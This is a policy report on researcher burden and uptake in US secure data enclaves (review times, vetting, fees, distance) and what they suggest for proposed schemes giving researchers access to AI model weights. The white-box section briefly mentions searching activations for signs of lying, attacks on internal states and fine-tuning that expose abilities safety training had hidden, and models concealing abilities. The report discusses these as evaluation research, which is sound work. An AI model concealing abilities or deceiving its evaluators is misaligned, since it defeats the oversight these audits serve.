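# Researcher burden and uptake in secure data enclaves, and what they predict for access to AI model weights

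## What secure enclaves require of researchers, and what is proposed for model weights

A secure data enclave is a controlled physical or virtual environment where approved researchers analyse confidential data that they cannot take away. Statistical agencies run them because the records behind their published tables (census forms, tax returns, a firm's payroll) hold far more information than the tables do, and because the agencies have promised the people and firms who supplied the records that nobody outside will see them.

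Researchers in AI safety and governance have proposed a similar arrangement for AI model weights, the learned numbers that make up a model. Anyone with a copy of the weights can run and alter the model, and many of the companies that build the most capable models keep their weights private. A weight access scheme would let outside researchers compute on a closed model's weights or internal states without receiving a copy. Most such schemes are still proposals or trials, so there is little direct evidence of who would use them. Statistical enclaves have been open for decades, and for much of that time their users have complained about slow approval, travel, fees and limited tools.

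### An enclave project from start to finish

The US Census Bureau manages the Federal Statistical Research Data Centers (FSRDCs), a network of research data centres, which are secure data enclaves run by or for a statistical agency. Its published rules describe every stage of a project. Many hosts base rules like these on *The Five Safes*, a framework in which the host considers together whether the project is appropriate, the people are trustworthy, the data carry little disclosure risk, the setting is secure and the outputs do not reveal confidential information.

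A researcher starts by searching an online catalogue and reading the documentation, but cannot open the data files. The researcher then talks to the administrator of the nearest centre, who will probably ask for a two- or three-page overview. According to the Census Bureau's *FSRDC Research Proposal Guidelines* (2026), researchers should expect to take the proposal through several drafts with the administrator, and the centre's executive director should have agreed to host the team before it submits anything. The burden at this stage is mostly uncertainty, because the researcher spends weeks on a proposal for using data they have never seen.

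The proposal differs from a grant application because the researcher has to explain why public data cannot answer the question, write out the equations to be estimated and describe the results the team will want to take out of the enclave. US law also requires the project to benefit the Census Bureau's programmes under at least one of thirteen criteria, or two if it uses federal tax information. An economist who wants to study mergers may therefore also have to offer to assess how well the Bureau's business register records them.

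The host then decides whether to approve the application. The Census Bureau's *Restricted-Use Data Application Process* sets a maximum of twelve weeks from receipt of the application to a decision, but warns that other bodies that supplied the data may conduct their own, longer reviews. Review time is the interval from submission to the host's decision, so it excludes drafting the application and any vetting after the decision.

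Vetting can take longer than review. After a project is approved, each researcher who will touch the data applies for Special Sworn Status, which involves fingerprints, a background investigation and an interview. The Census Bureau tells applicants to plan for at least three to four months. Applicants must have lived in the United States for 36 of the past 60 months, and a researcher who works abroad for three months or more loses the status and has to reapply on return. Researchers swear an oath that binds them for life, with penalties for disclosure of up to $250,000 and five years in prison. If review takes its full twelve weeks and vetting takes the stated minimum, analysis begins six to seven months after submission.

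Most newcomers do their analysis in a locked room at the centre. The Census Bureau's *Researcher Handbook* (2026) describes terminals that have no hard drives and connect to the Bureau's servers, without access to email or the internet. Stata, SAS, R and Python are available, but a team that needs another package must justify it and pay for the licence. Researchers cannot load their own files, so staff do it for them. Some experienced users may work remotely on some datasets. Fees vary by agency and by centre. The Census Bureau's *FSRDC Network Fees* (2025) lists no direct charge for the Bureau's own data and a minimum of $3,000 per project for data from the National Center for Health Statistics.

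The host must check everything before it leaves the room, a step called output review, or disclosure review at statistical agencies. It covers tables, coefficients and even handwritten notes, which the researcher has to type up and submit. The Census Bureau advises allowing at least six weeks for a typical release, and it rejects badly documented requests, which then have to start again. A project that releases more than 5,000 estimates from one sample faces an additional review. The Bureau strongly discourages releasing intermediate results that won't be published, although it has a faster route for researchers who need only the sign and statistical significance of an estimate. Even members of the same team may not discuss uncleared results outside the centre. This wait is harder on a project than the wait for approval because it recurs whenever comments from a supervisor or seminar audience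 require another release.

The Census Bureau says projects typically last 36 to 60 months. Journals often ask for new analyses after a project's term has ended, and the Bureau allows each project two reactivations of up to a year for this purpose, if the work uses no new data and the researcher can name a further benefit to the Bureau.

### Two things called an enclave

Proposals for AI use "enclave" in a second sense, to mean a protected region of a processor that hides code and data from whoever operates the machine. This hardware enclave, also called a trusted execution environment, can produce an attestation, a cryptographic proof of which program is running. In *Auditing a frontier model without seeing its weights*, McCann-Sayles and Verma (2026) describe how an audit could use one. The auditor supplies the test questions and the code, the company supplies the weights, and both agree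 on the computation. It runs inside the hardware enclave, and the auditor receives only the results. McCann-Sayles and Verma write for Tinfoil, which sells the platform they describe. The Future of Life Institute's *Hardware-backed compute governance* presents a demonstration of the reverse arrangement, in which a borrower runs someone else's model on the borrower's own machines and the hardware hides the weights from the borrower.

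A secure data enclave, by contrast, is an institution made up of staff, contracts, rules of admission and people who read the output, and it needs no special chip. It can be combined with a hardware enclave, whose attestation establishes which program ran, but somebody still has to decide whether a given doctoral student may run that program and whether the results reveal too much about the model. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026) uses "enclave" in another sense, reserving the term "Weight Enclaves" for subnetworks isolated from outside connections that host models and the systems that work directly on their weights.

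The distinction matters for predicting use because better chips could reduce a company's fear of theft, and perhaps lead it to relax its rules, but would not by themselves shorten an application form.

### What white-box access adds

A toy example shows what researchers would be looking at. Take a single unit in a model, with one weight, *w* = 0.5, and an input *x* = 2. The value it passes on, its activation, is *wx* = 1. Suppose the right value was 3. A common measure of the error, or loss, is the squared difference:

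*L* = (*wx* − 3)² = 4

The gradient is the rate at which the loss changes as the weight changes:

d*L*/d*w* = 2*x*(*wx* − 3) = −8

Raising *w* by 0.01 therefore lowers the loss by about 0.08. Training a large model means making adjustments like this to billions of weights at once. The weights stay fixed after training, but the activations change with each prompt. A researcher with the right access can compute gradients for any loss they choose, including one that measures how close the model comes to giving a forbidden answer.

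Ordinary users have black-box access, meaning they type something in and read what comes out. White-box access includes the model's internals, such as weights, activations and gradients. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) places a grey-box level between the two, for limited views such as the probabilities a model assigns to each possible next word. The paper's review of the deeper levels describes how researchers can search activations for a pattern that accompanies lying. Attacks on the model's internal states can expose dangerous behaviour that prompting had not revealed. Fine-tuning, or further training on chosen examples, can bring out abilities that safety training had hidden, and so gives a better estimate of the worst a model could do.

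*Structured Access for Third-Party Research on Frontier AI Models* (Bucknall and Trager, 2023), which drew on a literature survey and interviews with researchers, found that many safety evaluations of the time only required sending prompts and collecting answers. Interpretability research, which tries to explain how a model arrives at its behaviour, needed some of the deepest access, since it often requires both inspecting and changing the model's internals. Some researchers had dropped agendas altogether because they lacked access to a suitable model, particularly agendas on behaviour that only the most capable systems exhibit.

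### What a weight access scheme would offer

The proposals differ mainly in where the researcher works. Bucknall and Trager recommend a "research API", a remote interface with more functions than the commercial one, while the weights stay on the company's servers. *Take SCIFs, it's dangerous to go alone*, by Volkov, Schroeder de Witt and Ladish, argues for secure reading rooms like those used for classified material, where auditors would hand in their phones and then work freely with the weights. McCann-Sayles and Verma describe a hardware version, designed by the Brussels think tank Pour Demain, that would let an auditor record activations, alter them to steer the model, and compute gradients with respect to the input. *Beyond the Binary*, by Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025), suggests sandboxes where researchers could work with a model without access to its raw weights. It also suggests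 letting credentialed researchers download some models, following the example of biomedical repositories such as UK Biobank. Because this would give researchers a copy, it is not a weight access scheme in the sense used above.

Little is known about how much these measures would slow researchers down. In a footnote, Volkov and colleagues ask whether a reading room would cut an auditor's productivity by 20 per cent, a factor of two or a factor of ten, and leave the question to future work. Charnock and colleagues think that privacy-preserving tools, including secure enclaves, will probably have to become less burdensome to operate before anyone can rely on them at scale.

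Researchers would still have to apply, undergo some vetting and use the host's choice of software, much as they do at a research data centre. Output review would have a different purpose. A statistical agency checks results to protect the people in the data, whereas an AI company would check them to protect the model, since an outsider can sometimes work out a model's size and architecture from the probabilities it returns. The volume of material is also far greater. If a model's layers are 8,000 numbers wide, one layer produces 8,000 activations for every word fragment it processes, which exceeds the 5,000 estimates that trigger additional review at the Census Bureau. The comparison is loose, because researchers don't publish raw activations in tables. But interpretability researchers work with the kind of intermediate material that statistical hosts least like to release, so a scheme would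 have to let them do that work inside the enclave.

Timing may be the larger difference. Many of the proposals are meant for auditors, who test a model shortly before its release. Charnock and colleagues report that the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI treats 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations. A single output review at a research data centre takes longer. An academic with a three-year project could tolerate delays that would make an audit pointless, so evidence from statistical enclaves applies more directly to academics than to auditors.

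### How to read figures on use

Uptake means actual use of a scheme and is usually measured by applications, active projects and publications, which can diverge widely. Applications respond fastest to a change in the rules, but where an administrator talks to researchers first, as in the FSRDCs, many weak or discouraged candidates drop out before applying. In a steady state, the number of active projects equals the number started each year multiplied by their average duration in years, so 100 new projects a year lasting four years each make 400 active ones. If new projects fell by half, the number of active projects would take four years to show the whole decline, and a host that made projects take longer would appear busier. Publications come last and reflect only the projects that succeeded. Their number also depends on the host's rules. The Census Bureau, for example, requires at least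 one working paper from every project that uses its internal data.

Even an accurate count of users does not show why use is low. The burden may keep researchers away, or few may need the material because public data serve them well enough. People who never applied also leave no record, so a host's approval rate and review time do not account for researchers who read the instructions and chose another topic.

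Some researchers are deterred and never apply, some apply and are refused, and others give up midway, perhaps after approval, when the vetting drags on or their doctoral funding ends. Hosts can count refusals and abandoned projects, but they have to infer deterrence. One way is to ask researchers directly, as Bucknall and Trager did, though people may blame access for projects they would have dropped anyway. Another is to see what happens when a host removes one burden and leaves the rest in place. If use climbs steeply after the host stops requiring travel, travel had probably been keeping people out, provided nothing else changed at the same time.

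### Two predictions

Researchers studying AI models have an alternative in open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download and run. These give researchers full white-box access on their own machines, with no application or output review. Users of confidential records rarely have so complete an alternative. This difference leads to two rival predictions about weight access schemes.

On the first view, burden will push researchers towards open-weight models. Much safety research concerns methods, or features that many models share, so one capable model may do as well as another. Researchers who can start work on an open-weight model the same day will not wait half a year for a slightly better one. Few would then use the scheme, however well it protected the weights.

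On the second view, researchers who need the closed model will accept the burden. Economists put up with research data centres because no public file contains the data they need. Some questions about AI similarly require access to a particular model, such as whether a deployed system conceals an ability, or how a behaviour arises that no open-weight model displays. There might be few such researchers, so a small number of users would not show that the scheme had failed them.

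Both predictions can hold, for different people. They differ about researchers who would prefer the closed model but could manage without it. If the first prediction is right, the number of these researchers who join a scheme should rise markedly whenever the host makes access easier. If the second is right, easier access should make little difference, because the people with a real need will already have joined.

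## The US Census research data centres: distance, fees and who uses them

When a research data centre opens on a university's campus, the economists who work there no longer need to travel to one. They still have to write the proposal, pass the background check and wait for output review. The US network grew a few sites at a time for 25 years, and each opening came close to removing only the travel burden. The expansion is therefore the best causal evidence available on how researchers respond when a secure data enclave becomes easier to use.

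Economists had complained about the arrangement for years before anyone measured its effects. The classic statement is *Expanding Access to Administrative Data for Research in the United States* (2010), in which Card, Chetty, Feldstein and Saez urged broad access to the records agencies produce in their work, such as tax returns and unemployment claims. They warned that the United States could lose its lead in empirical economics as research moved to countries with more accessible records. But they were speaking for their own profession, and their complaint can't show how many projects the rules had prevented. In *How Does Data Access Shape Science?*, Nagaraj and Tranchero (2023) set out to provide data on the effects of access, noting that most of the debate had gone on without any.

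### How the comparison works

In the 1980s an outside economist who wanted to use the Census Bureau's confidential records had to go to its headquarters near Washington. The first centre elsewhere opened in Boston in 1994, and by 2019 the Bureau and its partners had opened 31. Universities host most of them and usually share the running costs with neighbouring institutions in a consortium. The centre at Carnegie Mellon University closed in 2004 because too few people used it.

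Nagaraj and Tranchero reconstructed the careers of 10,060 empirical economists in the United States from their publications between 1990 and 2019. They counted economists as empirical if most of their first five papers were empirical. For each year they recorded whether the economist's own institution had a centre, and how many of the economist's papers relied on data available only in one. Because many papers omit the acknowledgement that the Bureau asks for, Nagaraj and Tranchero also matched the working papers that projects have to submit and obtained lists of approved projects through freedom of information requests. About 79 per cent of the economists never had a centre at their own institution. Of the rest, 928 gained one when it opened where they worked, 615 gained one by moving to a university that had one, and 532 had one for as long as they appear in the data.

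The method is a difference-in-differences comparison. Suppose economists at one university publish 4 papers from the confidential data per 1,000 researcher-years before a centre opens, and 12 afterwards. Over the same period the figure at similar universities without a centre goes from 4 to 6. Use rose by 8 at the first university and by 2 at the others, so the comparison credits the centre with the difference of 6. Those numbers are invented, but the regression does the same thing for all the economists and openings at once:

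*y* = α + β·*Post* + μ + δ + ε

Here *y* is the number of papers an economist publishes in a given year, and *Post* changes from 0 to 1 when the economist first has a centre at their own institution. μ accounts for each economist's usual rate of publishing, so the estimate is not inflated if prolific economists tend to work near centres. δ accounts for anything that affected all universities of similar research standing that year, such as a growing taste for empirical work. α is a constant, ε is the error, and β is the estimated effect of a local centre.

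β can be read this way only if the opening dates had little to do with how the local economists' work was already going. Nagaraj and Tranchero interviewed nine administrators and users about why centres opened where and when they did, and were told that chance played a large part. A university needed a grant from the National Science Foundation (NSF), which wanted access spread evenly across the country and so tended to turn down places close to an existing centre. Stanford did not get a centre until 2010, eleven years after Berkeley, because the two are only about 40 miles apart. Elsewhere, an application depended on having one professor who would keep pressing the dean. Some centres opened years after winning their grant, and consortia often chose their host by compromise.

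The design would fail if universities tended to get a centre just as their economists were about to do better anyway. A dean who pays for a secure room may also be hiring and funding more empirical economists. The professors who lobbied for the room presumably meant to use it, and keen users might move to be near one. Nagaraj and Tranchero tested for these problems. Before a centre opened, use at its future host university was not already growing faster than elsewhere. The estimate barely changed when they left out the economists who had applied for the NSF grants, or when they left out those who gained access by moving. Host departments did not grow faster or recruit more stars. Empirical economists still gained when compared with theorists at the same university, who had the same dean and budget but little use for the data.

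Even with these checks, a comparison of this sort can't rule out that a university began to support the kind of labour and public economics that uses confidential records in the same years as it acquired the centre. Nothing in the interviews suggests that this was common.

### What changed after an opening

Use of the data more than doubled. The estimated increase is 116 to 118 per cent of the sample average, depending on which background trends the regression allows for, and it took three to five years to reach its full size. The table gives the main results per economist per year. Its last column uses a newer method, by the econometricians Callaway and Sant'Anna, which guards against an error that can arise when places gain access at different times and the effect differs between them.

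| Outcome | Average | Change after a local opening | As a share of the average | Change by the newer method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Papers using the centres' data | 0.005 | +0.0058 | 116% | +0.0047 |
| Papers citing such work | 0.041 | +0.0107 | 26% | +0.0236 |
| Papers in top journals | 0.126 | +0.0230 | 18% | +0.0195 (could be zero) |
| Papers cited in policy documents | 0.252 | +0.0362 | 14% | +0.0454 |

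The first row is a causal estimate that holds up under both methods, but the increase is from a very small base. An extra 0.0058 papers per economist per year is one more paper a year for every 170 or so economists. Nagaraj and Tranchero put the gain for a whole university at about 0.2 papers a year, or one every five years. Even with a centre on campus, the average empirical economist would publish about one paper from its data in 90 years of work.

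This evidence partly supports both predictions about weight access schemes. Distance had kept out economists who wanted the data but could manage without it, and some of them started using it once there was a centre on their campus. Nearly all their colleagues carried on as before. Those colleagues may still have needed the data but been deterred by the application and vetting, which a campus centre does not shorten.

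After a centre opened, economists at the host university also became more likely to cite papers based on the centres' data, although they could already read those papers. Nagaraj and Tranchero conclude that a centre makes the people around it aware of what the data can do. Their case study is a famous paper on productivity in China and India by Chang-Tai Hsieh and Peter Klenow. Berkeley's centre had been open since 1999, but Hsieh, who worked at Berkeley, realised what it could offer him only when he learned that a graduate student was using the same data for a dissertation. The project began in 2006. The doubling of use therefore combines the effects of easier travel and word of mouth, and no one has separated the two. A host that let researchers connect from anywhere would save them the journey, but it would not give them a nearby colleague who already used the material.

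The increase of about 18 per cent in top publications is less certain than the increase in use. The newer method gives an only slightly smaller estimate, but its uncertainty range includes zero. The results for citations and policy documents are more robust.

Most of the productivity gain went to economists who had never published from a centre. When Nagaraj and Tranchero removed everyone who had, the estimated effects on output fell by only 21 to 25 per cent. The remaining gain went to economists who cited work from the centres or had many colleagues who used them. These economists appear to have picked up questions and methods, since they wrote more on the subjects that the centres' users study and mentioned quasi-experimental techniques more often. This account is plausible, but departments with many users of confidential data may also differ from others in other ways. If this account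 is right, a count of users will understate what an enclave contributes to research.

### Distance, assistants and fees

A centre's effect on data use falls by more than half at a distance of 50 miles. Nagaraj and Tranchero estimated this by drawing wider and wider circles around each centre and treating everyone inside the circle as having access. The 50-mile estimate therefore averages economists on the host campus with those an hour or more away, and the drop for people who work 50 miles out is probably steeper. Consistent with this, an opening raised use by 0.0030 papers a year for economists within ten miles of a centre but not at the host institution, about half the effect on the host campus. Few of these economists faced a long journey, so some of the decline may come from hearing less about the data, or from the small nuisance of working in somebody else's building.

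These distance estimates come from the same before-and-after comparison as the main result, so there is some reason to read them as causal. The often-repeated remark that an hour's commute is enough to stop a researcher from ever applying is an impression, formed by people who run centres, about researchers who mostly never contacted them. It agrees with the estimates but is not further evidence for them. Nagaraj and Tranchero attribute the remark to several administrators, while Nagaraj, Stipanicic and Tranchero (2026), in *The Importance of Confidential Microdata for Economic Research*, attribute it to one.

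Klenow, who was at Stanford, 40 miles from the Berkeley centre, told Nagaraj and Tranchero that he didn't think he would have started the paper without a co-author at Berkeley.

Other researchers send someone in their place. An economist adds a research assistant to the project, and the assistant goes through the vetting and then works in the secure room. The rules allow this, and the interviewees described it as customary. The economist spends money instead of time, which favours those who have money. Nagaraj and Tranchero compared economists by whether they belonged to a consortium, whether their department was in the top 20 and whether they had outside funding. In each comparison, distance mattered more to those with fewer resources. The difference was largest for funding. Beyond five miles from a centre, mainly researchers with external funding used the data. Even at prestigious universities,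 economists usually need an outside grant to pay a full-time assistant.

The funding result is descriptive, because grants were not assigned at random. Nagaraj and Tranchero identified funded researchers from the acknowledgements in the researchers' papers. Someone with a strong project is more likely both to win a grant and to persevere with a distant centre, so the strength of the project, rather than the money, may explain part of the gap. Still, researchers do hire assistants, which is one way money could make a difference.

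Fees widen the same gap. The Census Bureau does not charge directly for its own data, but a researcher from outside a centre's consortium usually pays about $15,000 to $20,000 a year for access, while members usually have the fee waived. A project typically lasts 36 to 60 months, which brings the total to between $45,000 and $100,000. There is no separate estimate of how many researchers the fee deters. Among researchers at a distance from a centre, consortium members use the data more than non-members do, but they also have a local administrator to talk to and colleagues who know the system.

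### Who uses the data

Nagaraj and colleagues also studied what share of economics papers use the Bureau's confidential data, and who writes them. Their 2026 chapter summarises their article *Restricted-Access Data in Economics* (2025). Of 91,570 papers that US-based economists published in 158 journals between 1991 and 2019, 589 used the data. The share rose from 0.21 per cent in 1991 to 1.27 per cent in 2019. The 589 papers came from 525 of the 17,820 authors in the sample.

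Users of Census data tended to be established researchers. In 59 per cent of the papers that used the data, at least one author had already published in one of the five most prestigious economics journals, compared with 38 per cent of other papers. The difference persisted after adjusting for the number of authors, their seniority, the field and the year. Use seems to be less closely linked to institution than to publication record, since 42 per cent of the Census-data papers had an author from a top-ten department, compared with 35 per cent of other papers.

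These findings are descriptive and have more than one possible explanation. One is that established economists can afford assistants and can wait. An interviewee told Nagaraj and Tranchero that it would be dangerous for a new assistant professor to rely on a centre for tenure because everything takes so long, although a researcher who had started as a graduate student might do well out of it. Another is that established economists may have more ideas that require confidential data, or find it easier to convince a reviewer that they do. The figures for authors are consistent with both explanations. The evidence on distance gives some support to the first, because distance affected people with the fewest resources most.

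The small overall share, 1.27 per cent, is even harder to interpret because we don't know how many papers could have made good use of the data. If 2 per cent of economics papers address questions that need these records, most of the researchers who need them are getting access, but if 20 per cent do, hardly any are. The sample includes macroeconomists, econometricians who develop methods, and people who study other countries, few of whom would use a US payroll file even if it were freely available online. Others in the sample have never heard of the centres.

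Published papers also undercount the people who used a centre. Nagaraj and Tranchero found that only about 48 per cent of the centres' working papers had appeared in journals or books by June 2020, a little below the usual range for economics working papers. The opening of new centres shows that distance kept some people out, but the share of papers doesn't show whether the application or the vetting did too.

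### Turning to other data

Economists who want to avoid a research data centre can sometimes use another country's records instead. Two of Nagaraj and Tranchero's interviewees thought this was happening, and one suggested that the hurdles in the United States had helped to spread the use of foreign data. The other said that the Census data are the best for questions about the United States, but that an economist who only wants to test a theory, and doesn't mind whether the firms are American, German or French, may do just as well with records that are easier to get. This distinction carries over to AI models. A third interviewee described weighing a slightly better paper against a nine-month wait.

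The statistical evidence for this is thin. After a centre opened, local economists published 0.0033 more papers a year that mentioned administrative data from other sources, against an average of 0.006. Nagaraj and Tranchero take this as suggestive evidence that people who learn what such records can do then look for similar records that take less bureaucracy to use. However, they found the papers by searching titles and abstracts for words that indicate administrative data, which did not distinguish foreign records from American ones. The estimate for survey data was almost the same, at 0.0032, but less precise, so it is not clear that the increase was specific to administrative data.

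The timing also fits poorly with substitution. If economists turned to other records because the centres were too much trouble, they should have done so less once their own campus had a centre. The increase looks more like imitation, in which researchers see the value of a kind of data and look for it wherever they can. Some researchers may be substituting and others imitating. Nagaraj and Tranchero also note that relatively few papers use a Census dataset that links workers to their employers, and mention as possible reasons that it covers only some states and that Scandinavian countries offer similar data. So the claim that American economists went abroad to avoid the centres rests mostly on the observations of a few well-placed people.

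### Asking the people who stay away

The Census Bureau and the NSF have been trying to find out why more researchers do not use the centres. America's DataHub Consortium's *Expanding Equitable Access to Restricted-Use Data through Federal Statistical Research Data Centers* describes a $499,406 project, led by the University of Michigan between October 2023 and January 2025, to survey people outside the centres' traditional base of research-intensive universities. That base is narrow. Castro (2024), in a presentation of the same title, counted 125 member organisations in the centres' consortia, of which 78 were universities in the top category for research activity and only four were in the category below.

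Castro, who works on the programme at the Census Bureau, also presented preliminary results from 360 survey responses and focus groups with 23 people. On a scale from 1 to 5, academics rated online access 4.9 on average for usefulness and in-person access 3.3. Respondents outside universities gave 4.6 and 2.7. On a separate scale from 1 to 4, academics rated their confidence that they could get support for travel at 2.6, and the others rated theirs at 2.2. Among respondents at minority-serving institutions, 29 per cent said they could easily find information about the centres, compared with 55 per cent at predominantly white institutions, though only 38 respondents were from the latter.

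These answers fit the evidence on distance, but they are weaker evidence than they seem. The researchers recruited respondents by email and through the centres' own networks, so the sample does not represent economists or social scientists in general. Calling online access very useful also takes no effort, so someone who gives it the top rating may still never write a proposal.

The people who did not answer the survey may be more informative than those who did. America's DataHub Consortium reports that non-profit organisations and government bodies took part less than expected, and did not seem to think the centres offered anything relevant to them. Removing travel or fees would not bring in people who see no use for the data. Castro observed that the difficulties in recruiting for the survey mirrored the pattern of use. Any study of this kind has the same problem, because people who have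 no dealings with the centres are also the hardest to survey. Some researchers in the focus groups objected to mentoring, a common remedy for low use, because they were already well trained and found the offer condescending.

### Whether the centres are worth their cost

Nagaraj and Tranchero cite an estimate that the network cost more than $7 million a year to maintain as of 2021. They argue that even a small number of extra publications can justify a centre despite low use, particularly if colleagues who never use the data also benefit.

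Nagaraj and Tranchero start from the cost of running one centre, up to $185,000 a year, and assign 77 per cent of it to economics, the field's share of projects. They use academic salaries to value a publication. An additional paper raises a professor's chance of tenure by an estimated 5.7 percentage points, and being denied tenure costs about $472,000 over a career, so they value the paper at 5.7 per cent of that sum, or $26,916. Two other methods give $31,167 and $29,828. If each of the host university's 45 economists produces 0.023 more top publications a year, a centre yields about one extra top publication a year there, plus whatever the other members of the consortium gain. They conclude that a medium-sized consortium of four or five institutions would recover its costs. They also estimate that $100,000 spent on a centre yields 3.14 top publications a year, compared with 0.48 for the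 same amount in NSF grants to economists.

The result depends heavily on how much the partner institutions benefit. If each partner's economists gain about two-thirds as much as the host's, a centre with four partners breaks even only if a top publication is worth $47,094, well above all three valuations. With eight partners, the break-even value falls to $29,772. Even if five partners gained as much as the host, the break-even value under the same formula would be about $30,700, still above the valuation that Nagaraj and Tranchero prefer. When they counted consortium membership as access, the effect on top publications was only 0.0065, too small to distinguish from zero. At that rate, a centre with five partners would break even only if each publication were worth roughly $64,000.

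The calculation also omits the centres' benefits to doctoral students and other disciplines, and the improvements that projects make to the Bureau's statistics. It omits drawbacks too, namely the months that researchers spend on applications and any risk to privacy. It takes the point of view of a university deciding whether to host a centre. Top journals have limited space, so some of the papers that a host university gains may displace papers from elsewhere. This matters little to the university but a good deal to anyone asking whether economics as a whole is better off.

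Increasing use of the existing centres is easier to justify than building new ones. Most of a centre's costs are fixed, so an extra user adds little to them. The centres also apparently have room for more researchers, since none of the people Nagaraj and Tranchero interviewed mentioned overcrowding.

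## The US common application: review times and suspended access

Even when a research data centre has free desks, researchers cannot use them while their applications are under review. Since December 2022, researchers who want confidential records from any of 16 US statistical agencies have applied through one website, the Standard Application Process (SAP), and the agencies have had to decide within fixed time limits. The SAP also covers enclaves that some agencies run themselves, outside the research data centres. It has produced published figures on the number of applications and the days they take, which economists' earlier complaints about delay lacked.

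### One form, many hosts

The idea for a common application came from a federal commission that reported in 2017. At the time, nearly every agency had its own application and rules, according to Garnier's *One Front Door, Years in the Making* (2026). Congress responded in 2018 with a law that requires a common form, common criteria, prompt decisions, public reporting and a way to appeal refusals. The appeals function came slowly. *The Standard Application Process*, a September 2024 presentation by Madray, still listed it among the features to be developed. Madray works at the National Center for Science and Engineering Statistics (NCSES), the agency that manages the process.

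The time limit for reviewing an application depends on how many bodies must approve the use of the data, which can be more than the number that supply it. NCSES's *How long does it take to review an application?* gives three examples. One agency alone decides on the National Census of Ferry Operators, and it has 12 weeks. The Census Bureau supplies the Longitudinal Business Database, which tracks American businesses over time, but the tax authority must also agree, so the limit is 24 weeks. Welfare records from South Carolina need the state's approval, which has no time limit.

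A reviewer can approve an application, refuse it or ask for changes. When several agencies share a review, a refusal by one ends the review for all of them. Researchers have seldom used the common form to combine sources. Only 17 applications in the first three years went to two or more of the agencies that own the data. The common form covers the process only up to the decision, after which each agency applies its own security rules, contracts and output review.

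### What the published figures measure

According to NCSES's *Standard Application Process Annual Report for 2025* (2026), researchers submitted 1,191 applications between the launch of the process and the end of 2025, including 317 in 2025. On average, the agencies reviewed applications within their time limits.

| Who must approve | Limit in days | Average review in 2025 | Average review since launch |
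|---|---|---|---|
| One agency | 84 | 53 | 75 |
| Several agencies | 168 | 129 | 115 |
| A body outside the process | None | – | 196 |

The mix of agencies changed in 2025, which may partly explain why single-agency reviews seem to have become much faster. Four agencies suspended some or all applications that year, including the statistics division of the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), which normally runs a yearly competition for access to tax records. Its reviews are probably slower than most. It plans to announce its next selections 96 days after applications close, which is longer than the 84-day limit for a single-agency review, although agencies can extend a review. Leaving out a slow agency lowers the average even if no other agency gets faster. The average also excludes applications still waiting for a decision. The 53-day average therefore mostly reflects agencies that were working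 normally.

Researchers submitted about 437 applications a year before 2025, and about 120 fewer in 2025. The tax division had received 177 applications across its two previous annual windows, so the loss of its 2025 window probably removed 80 to 90. The education statistics agency's closure to new applicants would account for much or all of the rest, so the fall is not evidence that researchers had lost interest.

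According to Madray, the approval rate across all agencies fell from 89 per cent in July 2023 to 80 per cent that December and 69 per cent in April 2024, then rose to 76 per cent in September 2024. Rates also differ widely between agencies. By autumn 2026, the SAP Portal's *IRS Statistics of Income Division* page listed 34 approvals and 143 refusals, so the division had approved 19 per cent of the applications it had decided. The division judges competing applications on scientific merit and on whether it has the staff to support the project.

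NCSES excludes withdrawn applications from all these figures, and the system automatically withdraws any application that has been inactive for six months. The figures therefore omit researchers who give up after receiving a long list of requested changes, rather than counting them as refusals.

### From first draft to first result

The official estimate of the time needed to apply is very low, at one hour per application. NSF's *Standard Application Process Portal* (2025), a filing with the White House budget office, allows 60 hours a year for 60 responses. The count appears to cover only people applying for the foundation's own data. An hour might be enough to paste a finished proposal into the form, but applicants also have to write the proposal. The Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) asks for five to ten pages, including a literature review, the hypothesis, the methods and an explanation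 of how the research furthers the agency's mission. Applicants to the research data centres go through several drafts with an administrator before they submit.

The review clock also stops when an agency asks for changes and resumes when the applicant resubmits, according to NCSES's *Standard Application Process (SAP) Reviewer Checklist*. If a reviewer takes 40 days to ask for changes, the team takes 30 days to make them, and the reviewer approves the new version 20 days later, the team has waited 90 days but the clock has counted 60. If NCSES uses the same clock to calculate its averages, they understate the wait for anyone who has to revise. Some applicants revise more than once. The SAP Portal's *Application History* shows that one Census Bureau project was approved on its fourth submission.

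Agencies start collecting information for security clearance only after they have approved an application, according to the official rule quoted in the Census Project's *FRN on Data Security Requirements for Accessing Confidential Data* (2026). The University of Utah's *Future RDC Researcher FAQ*, for users of its research data centre, gives the usual clearance time as three to four months, which matches the Census Bureau's advice. If the Census Bureau approves a project while another agency is still reviewing it, clearance can begin at that point, which shortens the process slightly.

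The table covers a newcomer who needs data from one agency and works in a research data centre. Two entries are assumptions, included only so that a total can be calculated.

| Stage | Time | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Drafting the proposal | 2 months | Assumed |
| Review by one agency | 53 days | Measured: 2025 average across agencies |
| Making changes while the clock is stopped | Unknown | Not in the metrics |
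| Security clearance | 3 to 4 months | Estimated by the hosts |
| Set-up | Unknown | Not in the metrics |
| Analysis up to a first result | 3 months | Assumed |
| Output review | 6 weeks or more | Estimated by the Census Bureau |

Review, clearance and output review together take six to seven months. With the time assumed for drafting and analysis, the first result leaves the enclave after 11 or 12 months, or later if the reviewer asks for changes. Data that several agencies must approve adds two and a half months, based on the 2025 average. The Census Bureau gives researchers the six-week figure for output review as a planning estimate, not an average of past requests, and the application metrics don't cover anything after the decision.

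Review is the only stage in the table with a measured time, and it makes up about 15 per cent of the total. If agencies decided every application on the day it arrived, this newcomer would save less than two months. A returning user saves more than that by not repeating the initial background check, and can start soon after approval. The process therefore favours existing users, as distance and fees do.

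Other hosts follow different steps that take about as long. BLS's *How to Apply* advises researchers to allow up to three months for approval and up to three more for a legal agreement between BLS and their university, whose terms the university cannot negotiate. Some BLS datasets also have waiting lists.

### The suspensions of 2025

All these estimates assume that the host stays open. In 2025 four agencies stopped accepting or reviewing applications for some or all of their data, and some also halted projects they had already approved. According to Madray's figures for September 2024, these four had received 56 per cent of the applications made to individual agencies. The share is still above 40 per cent without the roughly four-fifths of BLS applications that were for data the agency kept available.

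The National Center for Education Statistics (NCES) paused first, in March, citing a staff shortage. It stopped accepting new applications and reviewing pending ones, though it could still review output for some existing projects. On 14 March the American Educational Research Association (AERA, 2025) warned its members that NCES might cancel access to restricted data altogether, possibly within a week. In August 2026 the SAP Portal's *About the Agency* page for NCES still described the pause as lasting "until further notice".

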